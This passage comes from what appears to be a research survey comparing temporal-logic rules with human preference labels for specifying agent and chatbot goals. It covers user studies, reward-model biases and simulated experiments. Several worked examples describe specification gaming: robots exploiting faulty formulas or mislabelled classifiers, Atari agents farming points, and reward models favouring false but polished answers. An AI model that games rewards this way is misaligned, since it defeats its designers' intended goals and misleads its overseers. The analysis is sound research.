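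A deadline removes much of the difficulty. If a formula has a finite horizon H, a reward machine can count the steps and give a reward of 1/γ^(H−1) at step H if the run has satisfied the formula. This cancels the discount, so the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula, and the reward machine ranks policies exactly as LTL does. Finite-horizon formulas are also the ones with a PAC guarantee. Many practical tasks, such as delivering coffee, have a natural deadline.

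The five-state example proves that a shield's safety can conflict with the agent's freedom, but not that this conflict is severe in most environments. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, shields that learned from the agent's attempted choices stayed safe and gave the agent considerably more freedom than the other safe shields, although they sometimes needed large records.

The examples of faulty reward models are harder to dismiss as unusual, because training pushes a policy towards answers with high scores, including scores that are mistakenly high. An agent does not look for a door that hardly ever opens. The proofs do not establish how often real reward models make such mistakes or how easily training leads a policy to them.

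## Studies of people who write rules or judge behaviour

Proofs about LTL and reward models start from a formula or a set of comparisons that a person has supplied. If that person writes the wrong formula or prefers the wrong answer, the agent learns the wrong goal, however good the algorithm is. Several studies have measured how well people write formulas and compare answers.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

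Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years the team tested 90, 57 and 11 students from three successive runs of a university logic course, along with 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Everyone had some previous exposure to LTL. The team used the first round to find questions that people got wrong, and measured error rates in the later ones:

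| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work, because the team deliberately kept the questions that had caused the most trouble, and the students were supposed to use software only to check their syntax. But the researchers still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong, even though the formulas were short and described simple things such as three coloured lights. Every group made about twice as many errors when writing as when reading.

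The commonest mistake in writing involved "always", which people usually left out. It appeared in 47 of the 285 formulas that the 2021 class wrote. For the coffee robot, the result would be

◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ ¬decoration

Without the □, the ban applies only to the first step. On a four-step route with the trace {coffee}, {decoration}, ∅, {office}, the robot breaks a decoration on the second step, but the formula is still true, so a reward machine built from it gives the full reward. Discounting favours this route over a longer one that breaks nothing, so the trained robot breaks the decoration every time, as it would with no ban. A shield built from ¬decoration would protect only the first move.

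When reading formulas, students had the most trouble with "until" (U). Half of the 2021 class and nine of the 11 students in 2022 showed signs of believing that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Suppose a designer wants a robot to stay out of the office until somebody calls it, and writes ¬office U call. The formula is violated if nobody ever calls, but a reader with this misconception would think the robot could satisfy it by waiting outside forever. Training the robot to satisfy the formula would therefore reward it for provoking a call, for example by blocking the corridor.

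Some answers differed from the intended ones because the English was ambiguous. When a question said that a blue light "will turn on", the team meant that it would be on now or later, but some students described a switch from off to on. The team classed 18 of the 2021 answers as correct under a reasonable reading it had not intended.

### Checking whether a rule is safe

Designers also have to check formulas that a colleague or a program has written. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with 62 participants, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 sets of signal-temporal-logic constraints for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, they had to choose whether the constraints were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would keep the team away from its opponents and bring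 the flag home, whether no plan could satisfy them, or whether some plan could satisfy them and still lose.

Participants' scores averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give a score of 33%, but approving every specification would give about 50%, because half of them were valid.

The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the faulty coffee formula if she imagined the robot taking the clean route, confirmed that the formula was true of that run and approved it. To find the error, she would have to look for a bad run that the formula also accepts.

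Training in formal methods helped only a little. The correlation between familiarity with these methods and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred constraints written out in English to raw formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Siu and colleagues also found that none of 25 papers describing temporal logic as interpretable or transparent had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

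In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a teaching method. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each in a similar game. This time people could only approve or reject each specification, so guessing would score 50%. One group just answered. The other two groups had to draw routes first. Before approving a specification, they had to draw three routes that obeyed it and won, and before rejecting it, they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the specification.

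The group that drew nothing scored 62%, the group that drew without feedback scored 66%, and the group that drew with feedback scored 67%. The differences were not significant. However, with about 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. Drawing roughly doubled the time people needed, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

Drawing routes may even have misled some people. Those who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it, but three winning routes do not rule out a losing one. One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues propose, but did not test, having software search for such cases and show them to the reviewer. The software could use STL's robustness score, which can pick out runs that only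 just satisfy a formula.

### Translation by language models

Language models can write the formulas in place of people. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents a system built on GPT-4o that reproduced the reference formula exactly for 95.3% of the sentences in an academic benchmark on circuits, 94.5% in one on navigation and 96.7% in one on office email. Three other systems scored between about 90% and 96.5%. Exact matching is strict because it counts an equivalent formula written differently as wrong. But the sentences correspond to short, regular formulas with placeholders for propositions, so the benchmarks do not test whether a system can decide which propositions a task needs.

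Requirements in real documents are less tidy. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from seven software documents five times each. They judged the meaning of all 450 formulas by hand and concluded that such models are becoming useful assistants for this work without special training. They contrast this result with an earlier system for computation tree logic, a related logic that describes branching futures. That system reached 46.4% accuracy after training on synthetic examples, while a language model given only a few examples reached 2%.

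One of their measures, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If three of a model's five formulas are right, pass@1 is 60% and pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the five include a right one. But users benefit from the extra attempts only if they can recognise the right formula, and the capture the flag experiments suggest that many cannot. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore had each model explain which phrase of the requirement each part of the formula came from. Such an explanation can expose a missing "always", but it helps less when the requirement itself is vague, because a translator then has to ask or guess. The coffee instruction, for example, is vague about breakages after the delivery.

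The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) infers an LTLf formula from a user's judgements. The user labels traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, but never has to read or write a formula. For the coffee robot, the software could show a run in which a vase breaks after the delivery, and the user's label would distinguish □¬decoration from ¬decoration U office. The method combines the two families by using human judgements to determine an explicit rule. The researchers leave tests with human users, and with labels that contain mistakes, to future work.

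### How far raters agree

People can judge behaviour without knowing any logic, but they often disagree. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, hired raters matched the researchers' choice of the best of four texts less than half the time. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), a study of comment filters, 37 people without programming experience marked YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove". For half of the comments, at most 75% of people chose the same label. With a 75% majority, two randomly chosen people agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for coin flips.

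None of these answers was wrong, because the researchers had asked people for their own preferences. Some of the disagreement over chatbot answers also seems to reflect stable differences in taste. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a few examples from each rater to estimate how much that person valued particular features of an answer. These estimates improved predictions of the person's other choices, which would not happen if raters differed only through carelessness. Collecting more labels averages out careless mistakes but not differences in taste.

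### What preference labels reward

Movva and colleagues also examined what raters reward in seven public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two answers by a few active features out of a longer list. A language model then gave each feature a description. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant. Some of the largest effects were these:

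| Source of the labels | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
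| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance | +10 |

Some of these preferences conflict. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, while HH-RLHF raters prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. Mixing the two datasets therefore trains the reward model on contradictory labels. Developers can use the features to find and correct such labels. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples from LMArena, safety on a standard reward-model benchmark improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

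The regression measures association, so the 19 points for formatting may partly reflect better organisation or content in formatted answers. The features also predicted choices less well than an ordinary reward model, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.67 compared with 0.77.

Reward models can judge answers differently from their raters. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model on 25 subsets of the same data, with each comparison in 20 subsets and left out of five. This let them compare how well the models predicted a rater's choice with and without having seen it. On comparisons they had not seen, the models relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request.

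The reward models' performance on PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, depended most on which chatbot had written the answer. The models had learned to recognise the styles of popular chatbots, and did much worse on unseen comparisons in which a usually popular chatbot gave the less preferred answer. Raters provide valuable information when they notice a bad answer from a good chatbot, but the models tended to memorise these cases without learning what was wrong with the answer.

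The evidence on whether raters reward agreement with the user is mixed. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots trained on human feedback affirmed users' views too readily. But in their own analysis, most measures of sycophancy had little effect on how well the reward models predicted choices, while compliance had a much larger effect. Language models produced the labels for these measures, and the analysis covered only two datasets. The preference for optimistic answers in Community Alignment suggests that raters do sometimes reward reassurance.

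These studies provide little evidence on how people judge work they cannot check. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results do not show how often raters miss a mistake. One feature they measured does relate to honesty. On LMArena, an answer that claimed the chatbot could generate images, instead of admitting that it could not, lost only 3 points.

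Raters who cannot check an answer may judge it by a visible feature instead, as some of Ziegler and colleagues' raters seem to have done when they looked for copied sentences. Suppose raters notice a false claim 40% of the time and otherwise choose the better-formatted answer. They then prefer a false, well-formatted answer to a correct, plain one 60% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer 0.4 higher. Because all the raters share this habit, collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty in the reward model's scores without correcting the error.

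Researchers have also tried to make comparisons easier. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the robot's surroundings and chooses which pairs of paths to compare. Participants found its questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines comparisons with demonstrations given by remote control. Users rated the resulting robot as better at its task than one trained only on demonstrations, but they did not find the method easier. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one user found the comparison questions unclear.

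### When the same people use both methods

No published study appears to have asked the same people to specify an agent's task both by writing temporal logic and by comparing examples of its behaviour, so the error rates above cannot show which people do better. Errors in preferences are also harder to measure because preferences, unlike formulas, usually have no definite correct answer to check them against.

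The comment-filter study comes closest, although it involved no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues gave 37 participants 15 minutes with each of three tools, which let them label examples for a classifier, write keyword rules, or describe unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4. The researchers then tested each filter on 100 comments that its creator had labelled beforehand.

The three tools had almost identical overall accuracy, but this is a weak test, because participants wanted to keep 65% of comments on average, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 65% accurate. Comments removed by rules were unwanted about 10 percentage points more often than those removed by the trained classifier. Prompts caught over 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than either of the other tools. Participants found labelling the least demanding and least frustrating, but no tool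 was a clear favourite.

The best tool for each person depended on how clearly they knew what they wanted. Labelling was easiest for people who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define one, and writing rules was easiest for people who wanted to block a specific topic. One participant tried to block personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of insults with a list of organisations, but the rule could not specify that the insult had to be aimed at the organisation. Another worried that the comments she had labelled might all happen to mention Texas, and that the classifier would learn to remove comments about Texas. A reward model makes the same kind of mistake if it learns to penalise blue carpets because they happened to appear in examples that people rated poorly.

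Keyword rules are much simpler than LTL, and a filter does not plan a sequence of actions. No agent was being trained, so none could learn to exploit the filters' errors. The results are therefore better evidence about how people express preferences than about how a trained agent would behave.

*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) is a study of a simulated warehouse robot. The task is closer to reinforcement learning, though the robot used a path planner. The 31 participants, most of them from an engineering faculty, drew roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map, creating an average of 21 traffic rules each. They then chose between two paths for the same delivery up to 20 times, starting with a path that followed their rules as strictly as possible. The screen showed how long each path took and which restrictions it broke.

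All but one participant chose, at least once, an alternative to the path that followed their rules. Participants did this at some point in 62% of the tasks they saw, and those who had written more rules did it more often. After the software learned from these choices, the robot's journeys took on average 1.55 times as long as they would have without any rules, down from 1.81 times.

Participants may have written their preferences as strict rules. But the comparisons always came second, and the displayed travel times may have encouraged people to choose faster paths. There was also no independent measure of which paths were right. The experiment therefore shows that people revise their rules when they see the consequences, but not that they would have done better with comparisons from the start. A shield built from participants' original rules would have blocked many of the paths they later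 chose.

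## Experiments in simulated tasks

The comment filters and warehouse maps involved real people but no agent that learned by trial and error. In simulated tasks, researchers can train such agents under controlled conditions, but a program usually takes the place of the person who would judge the agent's behaviour.

### Rules that speed up learning

Rules can help an agent find its first reward when rewards are rare. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) tests whether a few rules from an easy version of a task can help an agent with a harder version. Because the environment still supplies the reward and the rules only suggest actions, the experiments measure how fast the agent learns, not how well rules specify a goal.

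In one task, on the office grid, the agent must bring both coffee and mail to the office and fails if it steps on a decoration. The rules come from the task of delivering coffee alone, where the agent goes to the coffee machine if it has no coffee and to the office if it does. In a second environment, DoorKey, the agent sees only a 7 × 7 part of the grid and must pick up the key that matches the colour of a door, unlock the door and reach a goal. Here the rules come from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Both environments give a reward only on completion, and the reward is larger if the agent finishes sooner.

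The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. The rules change both choices:

- In a random pick, each suggested action has weight ρ and each other action has weight 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments, a single suggested move out of four has a 57% chance instead of 25%.
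- In a greedy pick, the program first multiplies the estimates by 1 + ερ for suggested actions and by 1 + ε(1 − ρ) for the others. With ε = 0.5, a suggested action wins if its estimate is at least 79% of its best rival's.

The rules lose influence as ε falls during training. The multiplication suits these tasks because their rewards are never negative. Multiplying a negative estimate would make the suggested action look worse.

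Veronese and colleagues compared an agent that uses rules with an ordinary DQN and a DQN that gets rewards from a reward machine, running each method with five random seeds. They tuned the settings on easy versions of the tasks and kept them for the hard ones. In both hard office tasks, the agent with rules reached the highest average return. In an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, all methods did about equally well with one key, but with two or four keys the agent with rules earned more than twice the return of the ordinary DQN. In a 16 × 16 grid, it was the only one to do acceptably with one or two keys, and every method did badly with four. Checking the rules added at most about 5% to the training time.

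In the 8 × 8 grid with four keys, results were worse when ρ, the amount of trust in the rules, was 0.5 or lower or close to 1. At 0.5 all actions have the same weight, so the rules have no effect. Near 1 the agent depends heavily on rules that do not quite fit the new task. Partial rules can mislead the agent. The coffee rules, for example, send the robot to the office as soon as it has the coffee, even if it has not yet collected the mail.

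How rules are used in training can matter as much as how good they are. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, added similar rules to PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy's action probabilities in small steps. The first version multiplies the probabilities of suggested actions by up to two when the agent chooses an action, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. The second leaves action selection unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that moves the policy towards the suggested actions. In both versions, the influence of the rules fades to zero.

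In the coffee-and-mail task, the version that changed the choices learned fastest but levelled off at a return just above 0.65. The version that changed the loss started more slowly and finished highest. Their final ranking was reversed in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball around a box of moving balls and has to touch certain colours in order. The rules covered only "red, then green". When the task also required "blue, then cyan", the agent with changed choices reached the highest return, almost 0.6, while the agent with the changed loss did worse than PPO without rules. Murari and colleagues suggest that changing the loss early in training may restrict exploration too much.

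The version with changed choices also came close to the best possible return in the 16 × 16 DoorKey grid with four keys, where the DQN agent had failed. PPO without rules did not, with the same amount of training, so the rules helped. But the run lasted 100 million steps, ten times as long as the longest DQN run with a published training time, and used a different underlying algorithm. Either difference could explain why the DQN agent failed.

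These results are weaker evidence against reward machines because Murari and colleagues built their reward-machine baseline from the same partial rules, with bonuses for following them and penalties for ignoring them. In WaterWorld, a machine that covers only red and green describes only part of the task. A designer who knows the whole task would write a machine for all of it, and could then use counterfactual experiences to speed up learning. The comparison suggests that incomplete rules work better as advice that fades than as a lasting part of the reward. Neither team tested deliberately false rules, and Murari and colleagues do not state how many training runs their curves represent.

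### High scores without progress

Rules can also help when the reward is plentiful but leads the agent away from the goal. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb ladders to reach a young kangaroo at the top, but also earns points for punching enemies. In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary agents stay in a corner and punch enemies instead of climbing.

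Their remedy starts with a set of skills, such as climbing, each trained separately. Hand-written logical rules choose among the skills according to the positions of objects in the game, which separate software extracts. A neural agent learns from play under these rules and can later play without them. The researchers measured the score and, in 30 runs per agent, how often the agent reached the fourth floor:

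| Agent | Average score | Runs reaching floor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% |
| DQN | 14,822 | 0% |
| C51, a variant of DQN | 13,854 | 0% |
| PPO combined with the rules | 5,351 | 50% |
| DQN pretrained with the rules | 114,665 | 100% |
| C51 pretrained with the rules | 8,193 | 100% |

None of the three ordinary agents reached the second floor. The pretrained C51 agent reached the fourth floor every time but scored 41% less than the agent that stayed in the corner, so choosing between the two by score would mean picking the wrong one.

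The pretrained DQN agent scored almost eight times as much as the ordinary one, so climbing well earns more points than staying in the corner. Staying in the corner does earn more than climbing clumsily, and an agent that begins with no skill never gets past that stage. The rules helped the agent find a better policy without changing the reward.

Information about the objects was not enough. When Ye and colleagues gave PPO the same symbolic data as an extra input, it scored 14,247 but never reached the third floor. The rules and skills also have to suit the game. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine must collect divers and surface for oxygen, all three pretrained agents scored lower than their ordinary counterparts. Ye and colleagues suspect their rules or skills for that game were poor.

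### When the labels are wrong

In most of these experiments, the simulator provides reliable information about where everything is, whereas a physical robot's classifier can make mistakes. Suppose the coffee robot's classifier mistakes any mug for a cup of coffee, and there is a shelf of empty mugs near the office. As the robot passes the shelf, the labelling function returns {coffee} and the reward machine moves from "no coffee yet" to "coffee collected", so the robot receives the full reward of 1 when it enters the office. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.73 for a real delivery that takes four steps and 0.81 for a route past the shelf that takes three. A well-trained robot therefore learns to arrive without coffee, although the formula and the reward machine are both correct.

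A false report of coffee has a lasting effect because the reward machine never checks again whether the robot has coffee. If the classifier falsely reports coffee in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 63%. A missed detection only keeps the robot waiting at the coffee machine a little longer, while a false report of a broken decoration ends the episode. A single accuracy figure for the classifier therefore doesn't show how much harm its errors will do.

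*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* notes that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages assume that a labelling function is available, and instead learns one from examples. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, a classifier learned from 350 labelled trajectories to predict which propositions were true in each state, such as whether the robot was holding the red block. For each new task, a person supplied only a reward machine. The agent ran the machine on its own predicted labels and trained on the resulting rewards, with no outside signal of success.

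An untrained arm moving at random may almost never make a proposition such as "the block is lifted" true. The method therefore also uses the 350 trajectories to estimate how close a state is to making each proposition, or its negation, true. For every transition out of the current machine state, it combines how close the transition's condition is to being true with a rough value for the next machine state. The best result is the potential Φ in hints of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A coffee robot trained this way would get a positive hint for approaching the coffee machine before it had ever collected a cup.

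The agents learned complex behaviours from their reward machines, including some that were not in the 350 trajectories. Methods that did not build tasks from separate propositions failed. Once the classifier recognises "red" and "triangle", a designer can use both words in any number of tasks without collecting new labels.

A weakness is that the agent has nothing to check its labels against. New behaviour takes the agent to states unlike those in the training data, where the classifier is more likely to be wrong. If the classifier mistakes one of these states for success, the agent has an incentive to return there. Hints of this form do not correct the error because they leave the best policy unchanged, and that policy is the one that satisfies the predicted labels.

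### An automaton as the judge

A reward machine requires someone to choose the rewards for its transitions. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, propose to avoid this by using an automaton to compare trajectories, replacing the human in the method of Christiano and colleagues.

The program first gives each trajectory τ a score:

score(τ) = w_s · N(τ) − w_d · d(τ)

N is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, d is the distance from the agent's final position to the next subgoal, and w_s and w_d are weights. The trajectory with the higher score is the preferred one. A neural network then learns a reward for each action in each pair of environment state and automaton state. Its loss for a comparison is

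max(0, m − (R(preferred) − R(other)))

where R is the discounted sum of learned rewards and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the preferred trajectory leads by at least m. In the "static" version, the reward model learns once from the runs of a random policy. In the "dynamic" version, the program repeats the comparisons as the policy improves.

Alinejad and colleagues argue that this is not reward design, because the score only has to put trajectories in the right order. That is partly true, but the order can depend on the weights. Suppose one run of the coffee robot collects the coffee and ends six cells from the office, while another never gets the coffee and ends one cell from the machine. With w_d = 1 and w_s = 10, the scores are 4 and −1, so the first run ranks higher. With w_s = 3, they are −3 and −1, so the second does. No distance on a 9 × 12 grid exceeds 19 cells, so every w_s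 above 19 gives the same ranking, in which an extra subgoal always outweighs distance.

The designer still has to decide what goes into the score. Grid distance ignores walls, so a robot stuck behind a wall next to the coffee machine counts as close to its goal. Two runs that complete the delivery get the same score even if one broke three decorations, because the score has no term for damage. Alinejad and colleagues describe a second score that adds up the values of the automaton's transitions. These values come from an agent trained in an easier version of the task, and that agent needs its own reward.

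A ranking also does not specify how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can either complete one subgoal for certain or take a risk that completes two subgoals half the time and none otherwise. The automaton ranks two subgoals above one and one above none. With a margin of 1, a reward model that gives these outcomes 5, 1 and 0 fits the ranking perfectly, and so does one that gives them 5, 4 and 0. The risky choice has an expected reward of 2.5 under both models, so the robot takes the risk under the first and avoids it under the second, although nobody has chosen either attitude to risk. *RLAF* proves that the learned policy is close to the best one if the learned returns are close to the true ones on most trajectories, but a ranking cannot guarantee that condition.

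The experiments covered four grid worlds of 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 cells, a vehicle that collects items on hilly ground, and a warehouse robot whose state has 12 variables. In two of the grid worlds, the dynamic version became the most efficient after enough training. In the other two, both versions were competitive with the alternatives and often better. In the vehicle and warehouse tasks, both versions did better than a hand-written reward, a reward machine and a method that derives hints from an LTL formula. The results are mostly learning curves, without a stated number of training runs.

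Only the new method used the physical distance to the next subgoal, which weakens the comparison. The hand-written reward gave 3 points for each subgoal reached in the right order and 9 for finishing, and subtracted 0.1 per step, but it gave no credit for getting closer. An agent with the same reward plus hints based on distance might have learned just as fast, so the new method's advantage may come from the distance information rather than from learning by comparison.

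Second, the descriptions of the baselines are inconsistent. The main text gives the reward machine 1 point per correct transition, while the appendix gives it 5, plus 10 for finishing. For the LTL method, automaton states closer to success get a higher potential in the text but a lower one in the printed formula, which may be a misprint. If the code followed the formula, the hints penalised progress and would have slowed that baseline down.

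### Asking for "softer" steps

Some goals are hard to write as rules, even when people can say what they want changed. Most people could not define a quiet walk in terms of joint angles, but they could ask a household robot to step more softly. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) built a method around such requests in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*.

Before any user is involved, the developers rank about 200 clips for each attribute, such as softness or step size. A network learns to score an attribute's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula, where "shows more of this attribute" replaces "preferred". A second network, the reward function, takes a target strength for every attribute as input. It learns to give higher rewards to clips closer to the targets, using labels from the first network.

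The user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the program halves the range of possible values after each answer. If softness could lie anywhere between 0 and 8, the program starts at 4. If the user asks for "softer", it tries 6, and if the user then asks for "less soft", it tries 5. Three answers are enough to find one of eight levels.

The researchers tested four simulated tasks with nine attributes in all. For each task they chose 20 target behaviours that did not appear in the training clips, and counted the answers needed to come close to each target. The baseline was a version of ordinary preference learning with access to the same collection of behaviours. A trial failed if it needed more than 500 answers. The numbers of answers are averages over successful trials:

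| Task | Attributes: success | Attributes: answers | Comparisons: success | Comparisons: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes in a car | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with a robot arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not given |
| Walking on two legs | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

A second version of the method makes one small change at a time to the current behaviour and does not need a fixed list of attributes. It succeeded less often than the first on every task and needed between 5 and 12 answers on average. Both versions had the most trouble with extreme requests, such as very soft steps. In one case the robot's steps did not get longer when the target went up, and the search got stuck. The network that scores attributes was accurate even at the extremes, so Guan and colleagues attribute the first version's failures mainly to the reward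 function.

The table leaves out the human work in the first stage. Putting 200 clips in full order by comparing pairs would take at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute, or about 2,500 for two. In the lane-change task each new target saves 158 answers, so it would take 16 targets to make up for those comparisons. Rating each clip once would take much less work, as would ordering only some of the pairs. Developers with many users would save work overall in any case, because they can reuse the attributes.

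People may also need to give more answers than these experiments suggest. For the walking robot, the feedback came from a program that measured softness by how fast the feet moved and landed. Its answers were always consistent and reflected even small differences. A person might mean something else by "soft", such as the sound of the steps, which the network could not represent. People also have to supply the attributes. A network trained to discover them from unlabelled clips grouped similar-looking movements but did not arrange them in any meaningful order.

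### Learning a reward machine from comparisons

Comparisons can also produce an explicit automaton instead of a network. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that builds the automaton from a teacher's answers. The teacher sees two sequences of events and states which ends with the higher reward, or that the rewards are equal.

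REMAP keeps a table of sequences. Each entry starts as an unknown, such as x₁ or x₂, because comparisons do not reveal the actual rewards. When the teacher judges two sequences equal, their unknowns merge into one. REMAP treats two beginnings as the same automaton state if their entries match for every continuation tested so far. For the coffee robot, "coffee" and "nothing, coffee" would lead to the same state, since a visit to the office earns the same reward after either. When the table contains no contradictions, a solver finds numbers that fit all the comparisons, and the teacher checks the finished automaton. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a sequence on which it fails and the correct reward for that sequence, and the process continues.

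Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states and there are v possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 checks, or five for the coffee task, which has four states and rewards of 0 and 1. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than m·n², where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Checking a whole automaton is hard for a person, so a second version tests it on randomly drawn sequences. To be 95% sure the automaton is wrong on at most 1% of such sequences, the teacher would need to test 647 at the fifth check. The team ran this version 100 times on each of 14 tasks in an office grid and a simplified *Minecraft*. As the number of test sequences rose, the chance of finding the correct automaton approached 100%, and the policies trained on the learned automata did as well as those trained on the true ones.

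These results depend on a perfect teacher, which in the experiments was a program. Ordinary preference learning can allow for some random answers, but in REMAP a wrong answer of "equal" permanently merges two unknowns. A person who is right 99% of the time would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 comparisons without a mistake. People may also find the question unnatural, because it concerns the reward at the end of each sequence rather than the quality of the whole run.

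*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) combines symbols and comparisons more loosely, using a symbolic rule without an automaton to get more out of each human answer. The program groups paths through a maze that stay close to each other at every step, then extends a preference between two paths to their groups. This turned 100 human preferences into 4,115 and raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons from 80% to 85%. With 200 human preferences, extending them left accuracy at about 89%, but the resulting policy still moved through the maze better. Extending the preferences made the results worse when the process was repeated with new paths from the improving policy.

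The rule assumes that similar paths are about equally good. This is reasonable in a maze where only the distance to the goal matters. But in the office, a path past a vase and a path through it may differ by a single cell, so the program would treat them as equivalent.

### Tasks without a complete list of propositions

In the grid worlds, the designers know every event that matters before training starts. An agent delivers coffee and mail, or finds a key and opens a door, and a few propositions describe the whole task. An instruction such as "leave the office tidy" has no fixed list of relevant events. It might cover crumbs, open drawers and a stack of papers that somebody has arranged on purpose. Designers can add more propositions, but an automaton that tracks which of k items are done, in any order, needs 2ᵏ states, which is 8 for three items and more than a million for twenty. Alinejad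 and colleagues acknowledge that automata for complex tasks can grow exponentially. Designers can sometimes split the task among several smaller machines, but only if its parts are independent.

Missing propositions, such as one for spilled coffee, are also hard to notice in small worlds because the same list usually defines both the training task and the test. *Kangaroo* is an exception. The researchers already knew what the player was supposed to achieve, so they could count floors as well as points, and only the floor count exposed the problem.

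Another limitation is that the teachers are simulated. The results show what rules and comparisons can achieve when the answers are consistent and the symbols are mostly correct, but not which method would work better when people make ordinary mistakes.

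## Written rules against human labels in language-model training

In most of the simulated tasks, a program acted as the teacher. Chatbot developers have trained language models on the judgements of real people, and some have compared the results with training on written rules. OpenAI ran the most direct comparison, reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Starting from one policy on how a chatbot should answer dangerous requests, the researchers trained one model on rules that spell out the policy and another on ratings from people who knew it well. The models are several generations old, so the figures do not describe current chatbots.

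### Specific rules judged by people, general principles judged by AI

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then recorded whether it had. A rule reward model learned to predict these verdicts. Sparrow's training reward was this model's average score across the rules plus the score of an ordinary reward model for preferences. When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

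Specific rules made judging easier. Glaese and colleagues had two people rate the same conversations against the specific rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. A classifier that checked each rule also detected violations better than one that learned a single category of harm from the same data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 against 0.77. But when raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

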